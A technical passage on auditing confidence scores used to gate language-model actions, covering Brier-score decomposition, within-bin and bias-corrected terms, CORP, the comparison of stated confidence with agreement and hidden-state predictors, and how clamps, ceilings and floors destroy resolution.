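where the reliability term uses $\bar s_k$ in place of a single issued score, and

$$\text{WBV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k\sum_j (s_{kj}-\bar s_k)^2, \qquad \text{WBC} = \frac{2}{N}\sum_k\sum_j (y_{kj}-a_k)(s_{kj}-\bar s_k)$$

WBV is the within-bin variance of the scores. WBC is twice the within-bin covariance between scores and outcomes, and is positive when the higher scores in a bin tend to belong to the correct cases. Both are zero if all the scores within each bin are equal.

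Stephenson and colleagues use an example of 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface at points along the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. With few bins, the sum of the usual three terms overstated the Brier score of 0.19 by up to 25%, mainly because wide bins left much of the resolution unmeasured. They suggest including the two extra terms in a generalised resolution, resolution − WBV + WBC, which changed much less with the number of bins.

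With ten bins the discrepancy is often small. The three terms that Ghosh and colleagues report for stated confidence add up to 0.1724, against a Brier score of 0.1713. Siegert's *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) reports terms that add up to 0.0875, against a Brier score of 0.0868, for temperature forecasts in Dresden. But the discrepancy can be small even when binning hides much of the resolution.

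### A clamp hidden by coarse bins

Language models often state confidences that nearly all fall into one bin. The models that Ghosh and colleagues tested gave a number of 90 or higher, out of 100, in 13,121 of 15,000 answers. Here is an invented log with the same feature, before and after a ceiling of 0.95:

| Raw score | After the ceiling | Actions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
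| 0.95 | 0.95 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 |
| 0.97 | 0.95 | 300 | 270 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 300 | 297 | 0.99 |

The scores are too high, but they separate the cases well. The ceiling gives 900 actions the same score and so destroys most of that separation. An auditor who uses ten equal bins can't see this, because 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 were already in the same bin:

| Measure | Raw | After the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
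| ECE | 0.116 | 0.098 |
| Brier score | 0.1422 | 0.1420 |
| Reliability term, ten bins | 0.0142 | 0.0108 |
| Resolution, ten bins | 0.0119 | 0.0119 |
| WBC, ten bins | 0.0035 | 0 |
| Resolution, one group per value | 0.0251 | 0.0119 |
| AUROC | 0.797 | 0.614 |

When scores are grouped by distinct value, the ceiling removes 53% of the resolution. By the usual large-sample approximation, the 95% interval for the loss runs from about 0.008 to 0.019, so chance does not explain it. The first four rows don't reveal this loss. Binned resolution stays the same, and calibration improves because the ceiling lowers overconfident scores. The Brier score also improves slightly, because the gain in calibration is a little larger than the loss of resolution.

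An auditor using the five-term version can spot a problem even with ten bins, because the within-bin covariance (WBC) drops to zero. The three-term sum for the raw scores is only 2% above the Brier score, a gap few auditors would investigate.

### Small-sample bias

Narrower bins can overstate resolution, because small groups differ in accuracy by chance and the resolution term includes those differences. If $K$ groups are unrelated to the outcomes, their resolution still averages $\bar a(1-\bar a)(K-1)/(N-1)$. For random scores with 100 distinct values in the original log of 1,000 actions, that average is 0.0131, about two thirds of the resolution of the log's real score. If every action has its own score, each group contains a single action that is either correct or incorrect, so even random scores reach the maximum resolution.

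Ferro and Fricker (2012) studied this in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*. The standard formulas overestimate the reliability term and underestimate the uncertainty term on average, while resolution can err either way. They prove that no unbiased decomposition exists, but offer one with smaller biases. Let

$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k:\,n_k>1} \frac{n_k}{n_k-1}\,a_k(1-a_k), \qquad d = \frac{\bar a(1-\bar a)}{N-1}$$

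The corrected terms are reliability $-\,c$, resolution $-\,c+d$ and uncertainty $+\,d$. The corrections cancel in the total.

Siegert tested the correction on simulated forecasts with six distinct values and a true resolution of 0.0292. Over 100 samples of 250 forecasts each, the standard estimate was too high by 0.0032 on average and the corrected one too low by 0.0003. The estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.008 with either formula, so the correction does not remove the need for a confidence interval.

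For the original log, the correction is small. It lowers the resolution from 0.0201 to 0.0198 and makes the reliability term slightly negative (−0.0005), which an auditor can read as zero. It doesn't help with groups of one case, so it can't fix the result for a score whose values are nearly all different. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's R function *Compute Brier score and its decomposition and Brier skill score* returns the standard, within-bin and corrected terms together.

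The bias matters most when comparing a raw score with a clamped one. The raw score has more groups and therefore more spurious resolution, so even a harmless clamp will appear to lose resolution. The uncorrected loss can't be negative in any bootstrap sample, so an interval above zero doesn't by itself prove that the clamp removed real resolution. A simple check is to shuffle the outcomes among the cases that the clamp merged and recompute the loss. In the hidden-clamp log, shuffling would produce an average loss of about 0.0002, compared with the actual loss of 0.0132.

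### CORP

CORP, a method from an earlier paper by Dimitriadis and colleagues, chooses the groups automatically. It uses isotonic regression, which fits accuracies to the outcomes as closely as possible under the constraint that accuracy never falls as the score rises. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes this fit, starting with one group per distinct score. Whenever a group is less accurate than the one below it, the algorithm merges the two and uses their joint accuracy, repeating until no such pair remains. If 46 of 50 actions scored 0.91 were correct and 44 of 50 scored 0.92 were correct, they become one group of 100 with an accuracy of 0.90.

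Using these fitted accuracies as the recalibrated forecasts in the earlier comparison of three Brier scores gives a miscalibration term and a discrimination term. Neither term can be negative, and the decomposition is exact. If accuracy never falls from one distinct score to the next higher one, the two terms equal Murphy's reliability and resolution.

Dimitriadis and colleagues show why this is worthwhile using 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. Calibration plots of the same forecasts looked drastically different with 9, 10 or 11 bins, while CORP doesn't require the analyst to choose a number of bins. The European weather centre's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the base rate. A statistically corrected version scored 0.232. Miscalibration fell from 0.066 to 0.018, but discrimination also fell, from 0.044 to 0.030. With so few cases,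 the drop in discrimination may be due to chance, but the Brier score alone would not have shown it.

Isotonic regression can still fit some noise. In the original log, random scores with 1,000 distinct values would get an average discrimination of about 0.0009, which is far better than the 0.1324 from using one group per value. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) recommends fitting the recalibration on separate data, or cross-fitting, where each part of the sample uses a map fitted on the rest.

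CORP assumes that higher scores should mean higher accuracy, so it can't show where accuracy falls as scores rise. For the original log with its scores reversed, it merges all four groups and reports a discrimination of 0 and a miscalibration of 0.531. Murphy's resolution is still 0.0201. A discrimination of 0 is fair for a gate that uses the reversed scores unchanged, but an auditor who saw only that figure might discard a score that could be fixed with one line of code.

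Arnold and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that events forecast at 0.5 should happen less often than events forecast at 0.6. Language models' stated confidence doesn't always follow this pattern. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), models acting as judges were right in 39.1% of cases where they stated a confidence of 3 and in 33.9% where they stated 4. In a second condition, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 35.2%. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) also found that agreement didn't rise steadily with confidence when a model picked the best of several answers in one step. Choosing a shortlist first largely restored the expected order.

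An auditor can detect such cases by computing both Murphy's resolution on the distinct score values and CORP's discrimination term. The gap between them is the resolution that CORP removed by merging groups that were in the wrong order. Small groups produce a gap by chance, so this check works best on scores with few distinct values and many cases per value.

### What to report beside resolution

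Clamps create ties, so an auditor computing AUROC should check that the software counts each tied pair as half. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) warns that sorting tied cases by their position in the file lets any pattern in the file's order affect the result. The paper's confidence score took only four values, and for a related ranking measure the paper broke ties randomly 200 times and averaged the results.

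Ties can also account for most of a score's apparent weakness. *B-CARE* (2026) compared an error-ranking score that had seven possible values with one that took about 790 distinct values across 800 examples. It calculated how much of the AUROC gap between them came from pairs that the coarser score tied.

**Distinct values and the most common value.** The auditor should report the number of distinct values and the share of cases on the most common one, which shows how large the jumps between thresholds can be. Sun and colleagues measured both for stated confidence in 25 combinations of model and dataset. The median was six distinct values, with 58% of cases on the most common one. A high count is weak evidence of good resolution, because asking models for three decimals could raise the count but made the ranking worse in all six combinations they tested.

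**Accuracy and coverage at each usable threshold.** For the hidden-clamp log the full list is short:

| Threshold | Coverage | Accepted accuracy | Available after the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100% | 82.7% | yes |
| 0.95 | 90% | 86.3% | yes |
| 0.97 | 60% | 94.5% | no |
| 0.99 | 30% | 99.0% | no |

Joining these points with straight lines would suggest options that the gate doesn't have. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) describes a model that labelled film reviews and stated only eight different confidences. Rejecting 23.6% of its answers gave an accuracy of 97.9%, and the next available option was to reject 39.7%. When the paper compared five kinds of score, the share of repeated answers that agree ranked first if the points were joined with straight lines and last if they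 were joined with steps.

No single measure catches every fault:

| Fault | What reveals it | What can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A clamp or rounding merges groups of different accuracy | Resolution by distinct value, AUROC, missing thresholds | ECE, Brier score, binned resolution |
| Every case has the same score | AUROC of 0.5, one distinct value | ECE |
| The order is reversed | AUROC below 0.5, accuracy that falls as the threshold rises | Murphy's resolution |
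| The order is right but the numbers are wrong | Reliability term, ECE | Resolution, AUROC, number of distinct values |
| Extra digits are noise | Corrected resolution, AUROC | Number of distinct values |

In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave every support ticket a confidence of 1.000, although only 45.9% of its answers were correct. Recalibration changed every confidence to 0.480, which reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.541 to about 0.02. The AUROC stayed at 0.500 because all tickets still had the same confidence.

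## Choosing a confidence score that separates right from wrong

Recalibration can correct a score's values, but it can't improve how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Developers should therefore compare candidate scores by how well they separate the two, and calibrate afterward. The candidates use different information about the answer, and some require access to model internals that commercial providers may not give.

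### What each score can detect

**Stated confidence** is the easiest to obtain. Alves and Vermeersch added a field to the model's output format and described it to the model as the probability that its answer is correct. The model generates this number as text, so the number depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the answer. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) tested a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 500 questions about popular misconceptions. Its stated confidence was usually higher for wrong answers than for right ones (AUROC 0.301).

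The same model did much better when Hedna and colleagues asked it whether its answer was true and took the probability of the token "True" as the score. After they compared this probability with the one for each alternative answer, the AUROC on the same questions was 0.818.

**Token probability** is usually the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. For an answer of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, it is

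$$(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

Mean token probability measures how predictable the wording was, so a correct answer with several natural phrasings may score low, and a popular misconception may score high. How well it separates right from wrong answers also depends on which tokens are averaged. In Alves and Vermeersch's experiment, the AUROC was 0.80 for the answer's tokens alone, but 0.64 for the whole output, four fifths of which was formatting and a longer explanation.

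**Agreement among samples** is the share of repeated answers that match the most common one. It is low when the answers vary, but it cannot catch a mistake the model makes every time, because those answers all agree. Ghosh and colleagues drew ten samples per question, which took about ten times as much computation and allowed only about ten different scores.

**A linear predictor** estimates whether an answer is correct from a hidden state, the list of numbers that a model computes to represent the text so far. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. Alves and Vermeersch used the 2,304 numbers from the model's last layer at the end of the answer. They fitted the weights on 74,873 graded answers, which took less than two minutes once they had stored the hidden states. For closed models, they trained similar predictors on the text of the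 passage, question and answer.

The point in the text where the hidden state is taken limits what a predictor can detect. Ghosh and colleagues took the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, so their predictor could detect a hard question but not an error in a particular answer. They also trained it to predict disagreement among samples, not correctness. At the earliest layer where it became informative, the predictor failed to beat a simple classifier based on the question's words in 12 of 24 combinations of model and task.

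**A separate judge** is another model call that receives the question and the finished answer and returns a probability that the answer is correct. It can catch errors the judging model can recognise, but if the same model also wrote the answer, the two calls are likely to share blind spots. Alves and Vermeersch tested such a judge alongside Laya, a small model built for decisions of this kind, which outputs a probability without generating text.

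### Stated confidence against agreement

Ghosh and colleagues compared three of these scores on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using factual questions and math problems. All three scores were available for 842 test questions, and the models answered 28% of them correctly.

| Score | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
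| Predictor on hidden states | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best ECE but the worst resolution. Agreement had about twice the ECE, but also about twice the resolution and the best Brier score. The maximum resolution at this base rate is 0.202, the uncertainty term of the Brier score. Agreement achieved 31% of that maximum and stated confidence 16%.

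Even these figures probably overstate how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Ghosh and colleagues calibrated stated confidence separately for each combination of model and task, so the calibrated score partly reflects how often that model succeeds at that task. This counts as resolution, but it doesn't show which of the task's answers are wrong. Calibration raised the correlation between stated confidence and the hidden-state predictor from 0.086 to 0.83, mostly because the combinations differ in difficulty. In nine of the ten combinations with complete data, calibrated stated confidence never exceeded 0.50, so a gate with a threshold of 0.90 would have blocked every answer.

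Ghosh and colleagues also checked whether different ways of asking for confidence give similar results. They used three formats:

- a number from 0 to 100;
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea";
- a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer cost 2 and a pass earned nothing.

The criterion for treating the formats as measuring the same thing was set in advance at a rank correlation of at least 0.60. The correlation was 0.126 between the number and the labels, 0.247 between the labels and the choice, and −0.069 between the number and the choice. In the third format, where the models choose whether to answer or pass, the threshold formula makes answering the better choice when the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

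The correlations may be low partly because almost nine in ten of the stated numbers were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate with anything. Whatever the cause, a gate operator who rewords the confidence prompt creates a new score, which needs a new audit and a new threshold.

Agreement does not always beat stated confidence. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three models trained to reason at length before answering, on 17 tasks. The table shows average AUROCs:

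| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, averaged | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

With eight samples, stated confidence was slightly better than agreement in all three areas, although agreement was better on a few tasks, including law. Averaging the two scores with only two samples worked better than using either score alone with eight. This is partly because two samples can only agree or disagree, so agreement has just two values, and stated confidence separates the cases within each.

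The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so neither ranking will hold everywhere. But a developer who can draw two samples should at least test the combination.

### How much work each score can automate

An operator often has an accuracy target and wants to know how many cases the gate can let through while meeting it. Alves and Vermeersch measured this on their 10,705 graded answers, 81% of which were correct. For each score, they found the threshold at which at least 95% of the accepted answers were correct, and recorded the coverage, which is the share of all answers accepted.

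| Score | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration | AUROC | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor on hidden states | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 62.1% |
| Best predictor on text | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 22.7% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.051 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.2% |
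| Same model as judge | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0% |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0% |

The hidden-state predictor automated 62.1% of the work, almost three times as much as the next best score. Stated confidence automated none, because no threshold on it reached 95% accuracy. A developer who chose by ECE would have rejected the hidden-state predictor, as would one who chose by the original Brier score, on which it only matched a constant.

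The predictor's poor calibration has a known cause. About three quarters of the training answers were correct, so Alves and Vermeersch gave each correct answer a third of the weight of an incorrect one to balance the two groups. If an answer is correct with probability $p$ and correct answers have weight $w$ in training, the score $q$ that minimises the training loss satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = w\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

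An answer with a 90% chance of being correct has odds of 9 to 1. With $w = 1/3$, the odds become 3 to 1, so the score is 0.75. This makes the scores too low but keeps their order, and a threshold of only 0.53 was enough for 95% accuracy. Stricter grading of the training answers lowered the scores further.

Alves and Vermeersch recalibrated the predictor with Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve to labelled cases, and its ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.006. When the reliability term is close to zero, the Brier score is roughly the uncertainty term minus the resolution term, here 0.154 − 0.064 = 0.090. Recalibrated Brier scores therefore rank the candidates by how well they separate right from wrong, which the original scores did not.

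AUROC predicted coverage better than ECE did, but still not very well. Token probability and all three text predictors had an AUROC of 0.80, not far below the best score's 0.88, but they automated only 9% to 23% of the work. Coverage at a strict target depends on the answers with the highest scores. If some of those are wrong, good separation among the lower-scoring ones doesn't help. Raising the target from 90% to 95% cut the share of work Laya automated from 57.3% to 0.2%.

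A better score also makes human review more productive. With the hidden-state predictor at the 95% target, 43% of the answers sent to reviewers were wrong, compared with 24% for the best text predictor. That 24% is only slightly above the 19% error rate among all answers.

All these results come from one model with 2 billion parameters. SQuAD questions, where the correct answer is a phrase in a passage given to the model, accounted for 98.5% of the answers. The other 164 answers were to questions about misconceptions. On those, the judge had an AUROC of 0.66 and the predictor 0.62, a difference well within the margin of error. The same small model produced both the judge's scores and the stated confidence, so a stronger judge might do much better. Alves and Vermeersch also left out agreement among samples because generating several answers per question takes more computation. Both work for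 Egen AI, a consulting company that sells AI services and funded the study.

On 8,724 questions from six other datasets, the predictor still had the highest AUROC, 0.83, without retraining. But the model answered only 65% of these questions correctly, and the predictor's coverage at 95% accuracy fell to 20.7%, even with a threshold chosen on the new answers. No other score's coverage exceeded 0.4%. A developer who wants to gate file edits or price quotes will therefore probably need labelled examples of those actions, because a predictor trained on reading comprehension may not work as well on them.

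### Whether models can tell which answers are wrong

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that models may fundamentally lack the information to tell exactly which answers are wrong, even when their confidence scores match their average error rate. If so, choosing a better score would not fully solve the problem, and an operator could avoid errors only by giving up many correct answers.

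In one simulation, a model answers 75% of questions correctly and has a well-calibrated confidence score with an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%, it has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of them, and it would withhold less than 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

The published results that Yona and colleagues cite support a weaker claim. One study, using a method based on repeated samples, found an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. Another found at best 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions, and a third found 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies. All of these are well above 0.5, so the scores carry information about which answers are wrong. The methods tested separated right answers from wrong ones imperfectly, but these results don't rule out a better method. The simulation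 is also at the pessimistic end, because the cited AUROCs for factual questions mostly range from 0.70 to 0.85.

AUROC alone does not determine how many correct answers are lost. In Alves and Vermeersch's data, the hidden-state predictor accepted 62.1% of answers at 95% accuracy. The correct answers it accepted were 59% of all answers and 73% of all correct answers, so it withheld the other 27%, in line with the simulation. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.80, higher than the simulation's 0.71, but it withheld 82% of the correct answers at the same accuracy target. Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the whole curve of errors against lost answers instead of reporting an AUROC.

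The other half of their argument, that a model's confidence reflects its average error rate, holds only for some scores. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, measured the stated confidence of Qwen3-8B on mathematics benchmarks before any calibration training. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.72, but its ECE was 0.34, so it was far from reflecting the model's average error rate. In general, though, calibration is easier to add than the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A few hundred labelled cases are enough to estimate an average error rate quite well, but they do not show which future answers will be wrong.

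Yona and colleagues acknowledge an opposing view that the models contain the missing information but current methods fail to extract it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, found evidence for this in mathematics. They asked Qwen3-4B to solve problems and then state whether it was confident, and the model wrote "yes" for 97.5% of the problems. They trained a linear predictor to detect from the model's hidden states when a "yes" accompanied a wrong answer. When the predictor indicated a likely error, they rescaled the outputs of some of the model's later components after it had completed the answer but before it wrote "yes" or "no".

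This intervention raised the AUROC of the probability of "yes" from 0.665 to 0.903. It changed "yes" to "no" for 82% of the wrong answers marked "yes", but also for 11% of the right ones. For Gemma3-4B, the AUROC rose from 0.768 to 0.817. The hidden states therefore contained a lot of information about errors that the stated confidence did not reflect.

The disagreement comes partly from differences in the tasks studied. Li and colleagues tested only mathematics, where a wrong answer often follows from a faulty step in the model's working. Yona and colleagues limit their argument to facts that a model recalls without tools, where it may have nothing to check an answer against. An agent that edits code can run tests and inspect the results, so a ceiling measured on obscure facts need not apply to it.

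### Training a model to state better confidence

Instead of extracting a better score from the model's internals, a developer can train the model to state better numbers. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A common reward combines correctness with the Brier score. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and $s$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

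$$R = y - (s-y)^2$$

A correct answer at 0.9 confidence scores 0.99. An incorrect answer scores −0.81 at 0.9 confidence, but −0.04 at 0.2 confidence.

The average penalty is the Brier score, so training can reduce it by improving calibration or by increasing resolution. Improving calibration is much easier. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and always states 0.95, which gives an average penalty of 0.3625. If it learns to state 0.60 every time, the penalty falls to 0.24, although the confidence still doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. To reduce the penalty further, the model has to give different numbers to right and wrong answers.

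Wang and colleagues explain why training may get stuck before that point. Reinforcement learning rewards only the values that a model actually produces, and models start out with very few. In the three models they tested, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also came mostly with high confidence. If a model states the value $s_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push that training gives to this value is

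$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

where $u_i$ is the average reward for stating $s_i$ and $\bar u$ is the average over all the values. For a value that the model states 1% of the time, the push is at most a hundredth of the gap between the highest and lowest average rewards, even if that value would be the best choice.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward above, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise, and the model continued to use few values. The final test results are more favourable. Here are the averages over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight benchmarks of other kinds:

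| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Brier reward | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Fine-tuning on confidence examples | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Fine-tuning, then Brier reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Training with the Brier reward improved both calibration and separation over the untrained model, so a flat AUROC curve during training does not show that the reward is useless for a gate. But the choice of reward matters. C3RL, one of the five methods that Wang and colleagues tested, lowered the ECE on mathematics to 0.281 but also lowered the AUROC from 0.719 to 0.684.

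They use the fine-tuning stage in the table to widen the narrow range of values. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own outcome. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, a correct response gets a target of 0.8 and an incorrect one gets 0.3. They then train on equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that low confidence becomes common enough for reinforcement learning to reward. The model learns confidence from all responses but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

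Outside mathematics, fine-tuning alone nearly halved the ECE but reduced the AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. An operator who checked only calibration would have chosen a worse score for a gate.

Hedna and colleagues developed SECL, a method that trains a model's stated confidence while the model is in use, without any labels. It copies the score described earlier, based on the probability of "True". When the type of question seems to have changed, SECL computes this score for the next 50 questions. Where it differs clearly from the stated confidence, SECL adjusts a small set of added weights to move the stated confidence part of the way towards it. They tested the method on 2,000 questions from four datasets. The last column gives the Brier score of a constant equal to each model's accuracy:

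| Model | ECE before and after | AUROC before and after | AUROC of the copied score | Brier score after | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170, 0.050 | 0.510, 0.587 | 0.694 | 0.241 | 0.244 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225, 0.083 | 0.684, 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.222 | 0.229 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256, 0.056 | 0.558, 0.548 | 0.650 | 0.254 | 0.250 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251, 0.110 | 0.600, 0.521 | 0.675 | 0.251 | 0.223 |

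SECL mostly moved the confidence scores closer to the average accuracy. ECE fell by more than half on every model, but AUROC rose on only one. Most of that gain came from the misconception questions, where AUROC rose from 0.301 to 0.454, still worse than chance. On Gemma and Phi, the trained confidence had a worse Brier score than a constant score would have had.

The score that SECL copies had a higher AUROC than SECL on all four models. Hedna and colleagues write that SECL surpasses this score, but that is true of ECE, not AUROC. The copied score takes about six model passes per question, compared with 1.8 to 4.6 for SECL, but for a gate the better separation is probably worth the extra passes.

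A model trained to copy a score may keep little of that score's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. On Llama 3.2-3B, agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.728, higher than that of the score SECL normally copies. When SECL copied agreement instead, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.443 and an ECE of 0.432. A developer who trains a model to imitate a good score therefore has to measure the trained model's stated confidence as well.

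### Why recalibration appeared to reduce AUROC

Hedna and colleagues also compared SECL with ordinary recalibration fitted on labelled answers. Temperature scaling reduced the AUROC of stated confidence by 0.003 to 0.017 on the four models. Platt scaling reduced it from 0.510 to 0.481 on Llama 3.2-3B. A single strictly increasing map cannot change the AUROC, although Hedna and colleagues call such losses an inherent cost of recalibrating overconfident models.

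The likely cause is that they used more than one map. They divided the 2,000 questions into five parts (folds) and recalibrated each fold with a map fitted on the other 1,600 questions. This is good practice for measuring calibration, because it keeps each answer out of the data used to fit its own map. But if they calculated a single AUROC from all the recalibrated scores, they were comparing scores from five different maps.

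Small differences between the maps can reverse the order of two cases. The fitted temperature for Llama 3.2-3B was 17.6, which squeezed all the scores into the range from 0.44 to 0.56. If one fold had a temperature of 17 and another had 18, a score of 0.90 in the first would become 0.5323 and a score of 0.91 in the second would become 0.5321, so the case that originally scored lower would now rank higher.

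Platt scaling also has a problem when the original score is almost uninformative. The fitted curve is then nearly flat, so it gives every answer a score close to the model's accuracy on the questions used to fit it. About 57.6% of this model's answers were correct. If 60% of the answers in one fold are correct, the other four folds average 57.0%, so answers in that fold score about 0.570. If only 55% are correct, they score about 0.583. Folds with more correct answers therefore get lower scores, which pushes the combined AUROC below 0.5. The curve can also slope downwards in some folds and reverse the order within them.

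Hedna and colleagues do not report how they combined the folds, so this explanation is unconfirmed. Ties are a less likely cause, because they computed stated confidence as an average over the probabilities of ten digits, and that average can take almost any value. Alves and Vermeersch also fitted Platt scaling in folds, but they gave each fold the same share of correct answers and report that the AUROC did not change.

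A gate in operation normally uses one map for all cases, so it would not have this loss. An auditor who sees the AUROC fall after recalibration should compute it within each fold. If it also falls within a fold, that fold's map either creates ties or slopes downwards in places.

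## Checking clamps, ceilings and rounding

A single line of code, such as `min(score, 0.90)` or `round(score, 1)`, can make a score worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Clamping and rounding give several old scores the same new value, so the original score can't be recovered from the new one. Halving every score is reversible, because each new value comes from exactly one old value. How much clamping or rounding harms a gate depends on which scores merge and where the gate's threshold is.

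### The cost of merging two groups

Suppose two groups make up shares $w_1$ and $w_2$ of all cases and have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$. After a merge, their joint accuracy is the weighted average of the two. It differs from $a_1$ by $w_2(a_1-a_2)/(w_1+w_2)$ and from $a_2$ by $w_1(a_1-a_2)/(w_1+w_2)$. Putting these differences into Bröcker's formula for lost resolution gives

$$\text{resolution lost} = \frac{w_1 w_2}{w_1+w_2}\,(a_1-a_2)^2$$

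The loss is zero only if the two accuracies are equal. It doesn't depend on the value assigned to the merged group, so choosing a better value doesn't reduce it. Later recalibration doesn't reduce it either, because it can only move the merged group as a whole.

Here is the loss for each pair of neighbouring groups in the log of 1,000 actions:

| Scores merged | Joint accuracy | Resolution lost | Share of total resolution |
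|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.80 | 0.720 | 0.0048 | 24% |
| 0.80 and 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.0034 | 17% |
| 0.95 and 0.99 | 0.966 | 0.000192 | 1% |

Resolution is least sensitive to ceilings in the range where strict gates operate. A ceiling that merges the top two groups lowers resolution only slightly, because the formula squares the gap between their accuracies, and that gap must be small near 100%. But the error rate is 5% in one group and 1% in the other, and a strict gate depends on that fivefold difference.

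### A ceiling of 0.90

A ceiling of 0.90 gives the same score to the 500 actions originally scored 0.95 or 0.99. Resolution falls by 0.000192, or less than 1%, and AUROC falls from 0.787 to 0.778. An auditor who looked only at these two metrics would probably approve the ceiling.

The gate at 0.980 now lets nothing through, so its gain of 98 disappears. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.90, all 500 actions pass, 17 of them wrong, for a net loss of 367. Recalibration wouldn't help, because the merged group's true accuracy of 0.966 is still below 0.980, so the highest attainable gain has fallen from 98 to 0.

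The same ceiling does less harm, or none, when errors are cheaper:

| Cost of an error, in successes | Threshold | Gain without the ceiling | Gain with it, same threshold | Best gain with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 415 | 415 | 415 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 313 | 0 | 313 |
| 50 | 0.980 | 98 | 0 | 0 |

The gate at 0.80 makes the same decisions as before, because every score the ceiling changed was above 0.80 and still is. The gate at 0.909 stops working, but lowering its threshold to 0.90 fully repairs it. Only the gate at 0.980 cannot be fully repaired.

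A clamp does permanent damage only if a useful threshold lies inside the range it flattens and accuracy differs among the cases it merges. More exactly, the break-even accuracy $C/(B+C)$ has to lie between the accuracies of the merged groups, so that one group is worth accepting and the other is not. For the log's top two groups, this happens when the loss from an error is between 19 and 99 times the gain from a success.

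With a penalty of 50 for each error, accepting the 0.99 group gains 98 and accepting the 0.95 group loses 465. After the merge, the operator has to accept both or neither, so the best attainable gain falls by the smaller of the two amounts, which is 98 here. It would not fall if both groups were worth accepting or if neither was.

### Floors and rounding

If a gate's threshold is fixed, a ceiling can only make the gate stricter, while a floor can only make it looser, which is usually more dangerous. If a developer adds a floor of 0.80 to the log's scores, the 200 actions scored 0.60 rise to 0.80 and pass the gate at 0.80. When each error counts as a loss of 4, this cuts the gain from 415 to 215. Raising the threshold just above 0.80 would restore the gain to 415, because the actions originally scored 0.80, which would also be blocked, only break even at that loss. The floor wouldn't affect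 the gate at 0.980, even though it removes 25 times as much resolution as the ceiling does.

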